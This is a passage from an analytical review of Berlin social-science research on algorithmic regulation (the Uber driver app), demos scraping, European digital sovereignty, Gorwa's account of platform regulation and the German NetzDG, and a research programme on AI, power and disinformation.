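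They began with representation. The app records where drivers and passengers are and how sharply a driver brakes and accelerates, and combines this with maps and traffic data. As far as they could tell in 2018, it did not account for the condition of the car, the weather, the passenger's mood or any motive for driving other than money. Uber alone chose these categories. The data would therefore count against a driver who braked hard to avoid a cyclist, and he might have no way to record the reason.

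Direction starts from Uber's general goal of earning as much as possible. The company breaks this goal down into narrower standards, such as short pickup times, smooth driving, high fares and satisfied customers. It lets passengers set some of the standards, since they can give stars for any reason. Their expectations can shift, so behaviour that earned five stars last month may not earn them today. The standards do not seem to include drivers' health and happiness or the environment.

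For intervention, the authors looked only at ways of changing the driver's surroundings. They found four:

- **Coercion.** Drivers whose ratings fall too low, or who repeatedly decline or cancel rides, first receive warnings and then lose access to their accounts.
- **Inducement.** When demand in an area is high, fares there rise for a while ("surge pricing") and the area turns red on the driver's map.
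- **Information.** The navigation function recommends a route without disclosing why Uber prefers it.
- **Influence on non-rational tendencies.** People dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. When drivers try to log off, the app may tell them how much they stand to miss, with messages such as "Make more money, don't stop now!"

No human supervisor has to give an order. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Control and coordination through algorithms* (2020), the full study found that drivers gain some freedom over when and where they work, but the app heavily shapes the work itself, and drivers lack the rights and benefits of older forms of employment. This is a strong argument against Uber's description of itself as a neutral go-between, because one would have little reason to discourage drivers from going home.

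Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, the introduction to their special issue on the subject, overstate the Uber case when they summarise it as showing that non-compliance is almost impossible in practice and that drivers have little room for everyday resistance. The University of Warwick's *Uber drivers are gaming the system and even going offline en masse* reports on research which found that drivers trick the app into cancelling fares they don't want and avoid the unpopular shared rides. Some organise themselves to go offline together so that the shortage of cars triggers surge pricing. This takes a fair amount of coordination and uses Uber's own inducement against the company.

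This objection does not refute the framework itself. Eyert and his co-authors had borrowed Latour's idea of "anti-programs", meaning everything that pulls people away from the behaviour a regulator wants, and the mass switch-offs are an excellent example. The mistake was to infer the app's power over drivers from its design without also observing the drivers.

The evidence is thin in other respects too. The 2018 paper relied on three published accounts of Uber, described its own application of the framework as cursory, and said that the framework's usefulness still had to be shown in empirical work. Uber is also an unusually favourable case, because one company controls the data, the prices and access to the work. Researchers still use it as an example, as Wu (2026) does in *The New Architecture of Control* to illustrate a model of algorithmic management with layers for data, model, decision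 and feedback. A case with a weaker regulator, or with several competing regulators, would be a harder test.

There is also some doubt about how new this is. A paper from the LSE raises the question of whether algorithmic regulation is clearly distinct from other control systems, which also set standards, gather information and modify behaviour. The Berlin paper argues that algorithms make regulation more dynamic and different kinds of influence easier to combine. That is plausible, but it is a difference of degree, and a single case can't establish it. One would have to compare the app with, say, a taxi company whose dispatcher also assigns rides, hears complaints and drops unreliable drivers. The framework would suit such a comparison well, because none of its three components requires a computer.

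### Regulation of and through algorithms

Ulbricht and Yeung deliberately use "algorithmic regulation" to mean both regulation through algorithms, such as Uber's management of its drivers, and regulation of algorithms, such as a law that limits what Uber's software may do. They think researchers should study the two together because rules shape technologies, which in turn affect what rules can achieve.

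European data protection law gives people a right to contest decisions that a machine has made without human involvement. A driver whose account was closed in this way might use that right against Uber, so the law would regulate an algorithm that itself regulates drivers. But Ulbricht and Yeung warn that rights of this kind are highly individual and may fail to protect collective interests. For example, drivers have a common interest in how the app sets fares, and a successful complaint about one closed account would do little to protect it.

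When Yeung submitted her article in 2016, many people considered voluntary self-regulation by the technology industry sufficient. By 2021 the European Commission had proposed a law on artificial intelligence, and policymakers no longer dismissed regulation as harmful to innovation. The pandemic had also pushed governments to adopt their own algorithmic tools. Ulbricht and Yeung note that contact-tracing apps slowed infections far less than their supporters had expected.

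Some of the best criticism of the concept came from contributors to the special issue. Rocco Bellanova and Marieke de Goede studied a programme that searches financial data for signs of terrorism. Its goals were vague and kept shifting, whereas Yeung's definition requires a goal specified in advance. Such systems also flag people for closer scrutiny, which is more than a recommendation but not officially a punishment. Fleur Johns and Caroline Compton examined two United Nations platforms that map haze and cyclones. These platforms fall outside the definition because they neither decide nor recommend anything, but their developers make many consequential choices about what users see.

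Ulbricht and Yeung accept these points. They also concede that the concept covers only half of the subject, because it takes the data largely for granted. They compare this to studying what happens inside a factory while ignoring how the raw materials got there. In their view a thin "skeleton" of a concept is still useful, because researchers from different disciplines can add what they need. But this openness also means that two studies of "algorithmic regulation" may have little in common. Ulbricht had written about "algorithmic governance" with Katzenbach in 2019, and she and Yeung see no clear-cut difference between the two terms.

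### Reading citizens' wishes from the web

Governments can also use algorithms to try to learn what citizens want. Ulbricht (2020), in *Scraping the demos*, called this practice "demos scraping", combining "web scraping", the automated collection of material from websites, with "demos", the people as a political body. Officials, politicians or scientists reuse the traces people leave online for political purposes. They analyse these traces automatically to build a picture of the citizenry, which they use to justify policy.

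Supporters hope that this will make government more responsive and increase its legitimacy. A city might collect thousands of posts about its buses, find that people complain mainly about the evening service, and add more buses at night. Many residents would be pleased, and none would have had to attend a meeting. But the city would not have heard from people who don't post about buses. Those who did post would never have agreed to take part in a consultation, and the city alone would have decided that the subject was the timetable rather than, say, the fares.

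Ulbricht concludes that demos scraping in its current form is technocratic and depoliticising, and unlikely to narrow the gap between elites and citizens. In the terms of the Uber study, it represents people without giving them a say. Berg and Hofmann draw on her article in their account of "data democracy", in which governments try to perfect their information about citizens. They repeat the criticism that such approaches tend to replace participation with data collection.

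Ulbricht's article is a conceptual analysis of what advocates of demos scraping promise, so it can't establish how often governments scrape the web or whether policy improves when they do. Her criticism also applies in part to opinion polls, where elites choose the questions and respondents do not deliberate. But poll respondents know that they are taking part, and a good sample includes people who rarely speak up in public. Whether demos scraping widens the gap between elites and citizens may therefore depend on what it replaces. A city that had never consulted anyone about its buses would lose little by reading the complaints. If it gave up public meetings to do so, residents would lose their only chance to dispute the question itself.

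## Digital sovereignty, platforms and AI, 2020–2026

In July 2020 the German government announced that it would use its presidency of the Council of the European Union to make digital sovereignty a guiding theme of European digital policy. In the 1990s many people had expected the internet to make state sovereignty obsolete. Julia Pohle of the WZB group and Thorsten Thiel, then at the Weizenbaum Institute, set out to explain the reversal.

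### How sovereignty came back

In *Digital sovereignty*, Pohle and Thiel (2020) start from the traditional concept, in which a sovereign state is independent of other states and has the highest authority within its own territory. "Cyber exceptionalists" thought digital networks would end such sovereignty. No single jurisdiction covers a global network, parliaments legislate more slowly than companies innovate, and it is often hard to establish who is responsible for what happens online. Supporters of multi-stakeholder governance were less hostile to the state but wanted it to be one participant among several.

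Companies then built closed services in which they could observe and steer their users, which also gave states points at which to intervene. The largest companies came to run so much of public communication and commerce that Pohle and Thiel describe many of them as quasi-sovereign, and this gave democratic governments a new reason to assert themselves. Edward Snowden's disclosures of 2013 gave them another. Many governments responded by demanding a digital sphere under their own exclusive control, which Pohle and Thiel find slightly paradoxical, since the disclosures could have suggested that no state should hold so much power over communications.

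By 2020 people were using "digital sovereignty" to describe the autonomy of very different parties, most often the state. China developed the idea first, and Western governments came to make similar demands because they worried about the security of their networks. A typical measure is data localisation, which requires companies to store or process certain data inside the country. Deutsche Telekom proposed a related scheme, "Schengen routing", to keep traffic between European users from passing through exchange points outside Europe, but the proposal got too little political support.

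Other claims concern the national economy and its dependence on American and Chinese companies. Pohle and Thiel's example is Gaia-X, a project that France and Germany announced in 2019 to connect smaller European cloud providers through a common standard. A further claim, particularly prominent in Germany, is that individuals should be able to make informed and independent decisions about technology. The usual means are encryption, data protection and lessons in digital literacy. Pohle and Thiel are wary when policymakers make this argument, because it often treats citizens as mere consumers and can hide measures that really serve security or industry.

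These aims can conflict. A law that keeps citizens' data in the country makes the data harder for foreign intelligence services to access but easier for the domestic police, so the state gains autonomy while the individual may lose some. Pohle (2020) says in *Digital sovereignty*, a paper for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, that such conflicts between the state, the economy and the individual cannot be resolved.

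Pohle and Thiel treat digital sovereignty as a "discursive practice", a way of arguing for policies, rather than a legal status or a condition that a country either has or lacks. Most of the claims they reviewed expressed aspirations and did not refer to any existing instrument. Because strengthening digital sovereignty often means building infrastructure for control, they want citizens to be able to hold the sovereign accountable, even when it is a democracy taking on a large company.

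The argument explains the term's popularity well, but a political slogan can still refer to something measurable. Politicians invoke energy security for many purposes, but one can still count how many weeks of gas a country has in storage.

### Second thoughts

Pohle's later work is more critical of the liberal vision of an "open and free Internet", the ideal that digital sovereignty replaced. In *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty* (2023), she distinguished three types of dependency in the global digital order and explained the EU's claims to sovereignty by how Europeans perceive these dependencies. She concluded that the liberal vision had not held up. She suggested that the European debate could be the first stage in the search for another vision, but doubted that it would produce one. She also agreed with other scholars that "digital sovereignty" appeals partly because it is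 vague, which lets politicians of every party read their own priorities into it.

Pohle and Santaniello, in *From multistakeholderism to digital sovereignty* (2024), connected this to the group's older research on internet governance. They studied "discourse coalitions", groups of actors who share a way of talking about a problem, and found that talk of sovereignty was increasingly challenging the dominance of the multi-stakeholder model. Even democracies that support the model had adopted measures at odds with it. If Hofmann was right in 2016 that the model is a fiction that works because people believe in it, such talk is a serious threat to it, perhaps more so than any single law.

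With Riccardo Nanni, the two also edited a special issue of the journal *Policy & Internet*. Their introduction, *Unthinking Digital Sovereignty* (2025), dates the term's breakthrough to 2016. That year Donald Trump won the American presidency on a protectionist programme, the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which also binds companies outside Europe, and China adopted its Cybersecurity Law. The issue extends the subject to India, South Africa, Uganda and Indigenous communities, among others. This makes it harder to treat digital sovereignty as a dispute between the EU, the United States and China, but it also adds more meanings to an already overloaded term.

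Some researchers would now like to drop the term "digital sovereignty". The Weizenbaum Institute's *Sovereignty Exhaustion* (2026) announced a workshop at the WZB in June 2026 on the premise that this language is "both exhausted and exhausting". The WZB was the venue, while the organisers came from the Weizenbaum Institute and the universities of Utrecht and Toronto. They argued that nobody owns the whole AI "stack", from minerals and chips to software and markets, so power depends on who controls a particular point in it and can use that point as leverage. A country that makes an indispensable machine for chip production, for example, has influence over AI even if it has no large AI company.

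### Sovereignty as a shopping list

Many people who work on European technology policy don't share this kind of doubt. At EuroDIG, a yearly European conference on internet governance, Fabrizia Benini argued in May 2026 that Europe had become dangerously dependent on foreign digital technology, according to Digital Watch's *European Approaches to Digital Sovereignty* (2026). The European Forum Alpbach's *Digital Sovereignty*, the outline of an August 2026 seminar led by Zuzanna Warso and Timo Seidl, offers a working definition of sovereignty as the ability to accept a digital future that fits one's interests and values and reject one that doesn't. On this definition, sovereignty is a capacity that Europe lacks but could gain through the right policies.

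The policies are fairly concrete. A panel description from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, *From AI and Quantum to EuroStack and Digital Commons* (2026), lists EU investment in AI and quantum technology, and demands from industry and civil society for European alternatives to the largest cloud providers. For a civil servant, the question may be whether to build software, buy it or adopt an open-source program. *Shaping Administration* (2026), a meeting at Berlin's Creative Bureaucracy Festival, was about this choice.

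Pohle and Thiel's analysis is of little help to a civil servant who needs to know how long it would take to move a city's files to another provider and what the move would cost. Both can be estimated, and a city that could switch in a month is less dependent than one that would need five years. On this narrower question, the advocates of a concrete programme have the stronger argument.

They are weakest when they move from such measures to sovereignty in general. A European cloud provider can lock in its customers as an American one can, and a national police force can search servers in Frankfurt more easily than those in Virginia. The purchase makes the city less dependent on foreign companies without necessarily giving its residents more say. So it still matters whose autonomy a programme is meant to increase, and Pohle and Thiel's distinctions are a good way to find out. Looking for specific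 points of leverage, as the workshop suggested, could also make the programme cheaper, since Europe would not have to duplicate every layer of the technology.

### When governments regulate platforms

Robert Gorwa studied what governments actually do when they want to assert themselves against a platform. Gorwa, in *The Politics of Platform Regulation* (2024), asks why some governments intervene in content moderation, the rules and procedures by which companies such as Facebook decide what users may post, while others leave it alone. He distinguishes three strategies:

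| Strategy | What the government does | Are the rules binding? | Cost to the government | Potential effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convince | Uses existing channels, such as requests to remove posts or calls to executives | No | Lowest | Low |
| Collaborate | Negotiates a code of conduct with companies and others | No | Low | Medium |
| Contest | Passes its own rules, with penalties | Yes | High | High |

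A government's choice of strategy, and whether that strategy succeeds, depend on demand and supply. Demand is the political will to change the rules. Elections, shocking events and ambitious politicians can raise it, and lobbying can lower it. Supply is the power to intervene, which depends on the state's regulatory capacity, institutional constraints such as trade agreements or coalition partners, and norms about how far a government may interfere with speech. A government with strong demand but limited power tends to collaborate.

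Gorwa draws on general theories of regulation and international politics. He considers platform regulation another arena of political conflict, shaped largely by ordinary domestic politics, and objects to treating it as a separate policy field with unique dynamics. His view differs considerably from the question with which Hofmann's project group began. The two views are compatible, though, because a subject can have its own ministry and committees and still depend heavily on when elections fall.

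His German case is the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) of 2017, the first law in the world to prescribe directly how platforms must handle harmful content. The law grew out of a task force that the justice minister, Heiko Maas, set up in 2015 with Facebook, Google, Twitter and several civil society organisations. Large numbers of refugees were arriving in Germany at the time, and Maas had complained to Facebook that it was leaving racist posts online. By December the companies had agreed to judge reported posts by German law, to remove illegal ones within 24 hours and to make reporting easier. Nobody signed the agreement, and it contained no penalties.

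In July 2016 the youth protection body jugendschutz.net tested the companies by reporting illegal posts to them. Facebook deleted about 46 per cent, YouTube 10 per cent and Twitter 1 per cent. Gorwa calls the test crude and unscientific, but it convinced Maas that the voluntary approach had failed. Trump's election that November and the gains of the far-right Alternative für Deutschland in state elections also made the governing parties nervous about the 2017 federal election. In March 2017 Maas presented a bill with fines of up to €50 million. The bill would require platforms to delete obviously illegal content within 24 hours and other illegal content within seven days.

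Human rights groups and the industry both warned that companies would delete lawful posts to avoid fines. They had little success in Berlin, where the governing coalition had a large majority. The real obstacle was the European Commission, whose officials thought the bill conflicted with EU law on online services. EU members must notify the Commission of such laws and then wait three months. A formal "detailed opinion" would have extended the wait beyond the Bundestag's last session before the election and so killed the bill.

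Gorwa used internal emails and interviews with officials to reconstruct why this didn't happen. Andrus Ansip, the commissioner for the digital single market, wanted to send Berlin a critical letter, but the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, and two other commissioners did not want to sign it. Officials feared that an intervention would look like a defeat for Maas just before the election, and the Commission had no law of its own to offer instead. It negotiated informally, and the German government dropped two of the harshest provisions, which would have required platforms to search for copies of deleted posts and to store deleted posts for prosecutors. The Bundestag passed the law on 30 June 2017, its last day in session, after a 45-minute debate.

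The case shows why procedure is worth studying. The important compromises were made with a body that never published a formal objection, but anyone following only the public debate would have looked for them in the Bundestag. The evidence is also better than in the group's earlier ministry studies, which drew on eight interviews. Gorwa conducted more than 75 interviews between 2019 and 2023 with people in companies, government and civil society, and used freedom of information requests to obtain documents that officials had written before they knew the outcome.

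Gorwa's account of what happened is more secure than his explanation of it. He concludes that Germany could impose its rules "simply because it had the power to do so", which is circular if the passage of a law counts as proof of power. He partly avoids the problem by pointing to conditions that existed beforehand, such as the coalition's majority and ministry officials' two years of experience in the task force. His comparison of Australia and New Zealand is a harder test. After a gunman killed more than 50 people at Christchurch in March 2019 and streamed the attack on Facebook, both governments wanted to keep such videos off the platforms. Australia introduced heavy fines and prison terms within weeks, while New Zealand worked with France on a voluntary declaration, the Christchurch Call. Since both governments were responding to the same event with the same goal, the difference must lie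 in their countries' politics.

Gorwa deliberately leaves out what happens after a law takes effect, so governments can't learn from the book whether contesting works better than collaborating. The ratings in his scheme are expectations drawn from research on regulation in general.

Only part of the book is a product of the WZB. Gorwa was affiliated with Oxford and HIIG when he presented the German case at a conference in 2020 as *The Regulatory Politics of Platform Content Governance*. It became part of his Oxford thesis, *Platform Governance* (2021). He joined the WZB that autumn and revised and expanded the text there, mainly in 2022 and 2023. The American case, on laws in Texas and Florida, runs to 2023, so he must have done at least some of that research in Berlin. The WZB also helped pay for the free online edition. It hosted the launch in September 2024, where Hofmann gave the welcome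 and Clara Iglesias Keller moderated (Weizenbaum Institute, *Book Presentation*, 2024).

### Platforms, AI and domination

Iglesias Keller's own group at the Weizenbaum Institute studies the broader question of how digital infrastructure changes who has power over whom. *Technology, Power, and Domination* sets out the programme, which is based on a distinction between platforms and AI. It treats platforms as a way of organising society, because they structure markets, communication and social relations, and AI as a way of producing knowledge and automating decisions.

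A welfare office that uses software to look for fraud shows what the second half means. The software produces a kind of knowledge when it marks some applications as suspicious, and this knowledge becomes power when the office delays payments to those applicants. The group would ask who defined "suspicious", whether applicants can contest the result, and how parliament or the public could change the system. It also studies how civil society develops alternatives, and compares countries' strategies. The emphasis on contestation continues the earlier work on algorithmic regulation, but the new programme focuses more on the relation between state and corporate power.

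The definition of AI suits scoring systems and chatbots better than software agents that carry out long tasks on their own, because an agent that negotiates a contract or changes a computer system does more than supply knowledge for a decision. The distinction between AI and platforms is also becoming less clear, since a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people both organises communication and produces knowledge. The group says it wants to study how the two interact, and chatbots would be an obvious place to start.

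In November 2025 the group held a workshop on generative AI. The call for the Weizenbaum Institute's *Generative AI & The Faces of Power* (2025) invited conceptual, theory-building and comparative papers, in the hope that a common framework would emerge from different theories of power. On the first panel, Niclas Rautenberg drew on Husserl, Heidegger and Marcuse to discuss technical domination, and Anna Lena Menne spoke about interactions with language models. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff gave the public lecture, *The Power of AI* (2025), on what he regards as a dangerous alliance between technological ideologies and right-wing politics. Such papers can clarify what people mean when they call AI powerful, but they can't show how much a particular system changes behaviour. The group's earlier study of Uber had the same limitation.

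Rainer Rehak, an associate researcher of the group, published "AI Narrative Breakdown", a critical assessment of AI's power and promise, in the September 2025 issue of *FIfF-Kommunikation*, a journal on computing and society. Otto's *TechDo Digest*, the group's regular list of new literature, covers structures of domination, changes to democratic processes, regulation of and through technology, and resistance to digital technologies. Hofmann co-wrote *Mensch und Gesellschaft in der digitalen Transformation* (2026), a paper on design principles for the digital transformation that the academy acatech addressed to politicians, companies and researchers. The WZB as a whole also devoted issue 193 (2026) of its magazine to AI, under the motto "Mensch, Arbeit, Kontrolle" ("People, work, control").

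The group's stated questions about AI all concern power among people, companies and states. They do not include whether AI systems could escape human control, or how engineers can make them reliable. This is a reasonable division of labour for social scientists, but the omitted questions matter to the group's own, because democratic control of an AI system requires that someone be able to control it.

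### Is disinformation a symptom?

In 2025 Hofmann argued that disinformation expresses a loss of trust in democracy, and that new media, algorithms and AI do not cause it. She has long objected to technological determinism, and here she applied that objection to one of the most common fears about AI. Her argument also seems to go further than her 2021 article with Sebastian Berg, which attributed changes in the public sphere to social media and changing attitudes together.

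If she is right, a government that only deletes false posts or labels AI-generated images does not address the underlying distrust. People who think the authorities lie to them will find the same story elsewhere and may take the deletion as confirmation. The government would need to make institutions more trustworthy, which is slower and much harder to write into a law like the NetzDG.

Conversations with chatbots can shift people's political views, which is a problem for any version of the thesis that gives technology no influence of its own. If a chatbot subtly argued against its users' views on an economic policy and their opinions changed, the chatbot would be part of the cause, whatever those users had thought of democracy beforehand.

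Persuasion differs from disinformation, however. A chatbot can persuade people with true statements, and a false story can do damage by confirming what its readers already believe. Proof that chatbots persuade people would therefore not refute Hofmann, but it would count against her if a chatbot could convince people with no prior grievance of something false about their government.

A direct test would have to measure people's trust in democratic institutions and then show a random half of them false political claims written by AI. If Hofmann's thesis is right, mostly people who were already distrustful would believe the claims. If trusting people also believed the claims, and this lowered their trust in the following months, disinformation would be a cause of declining trust as well as a symptom.
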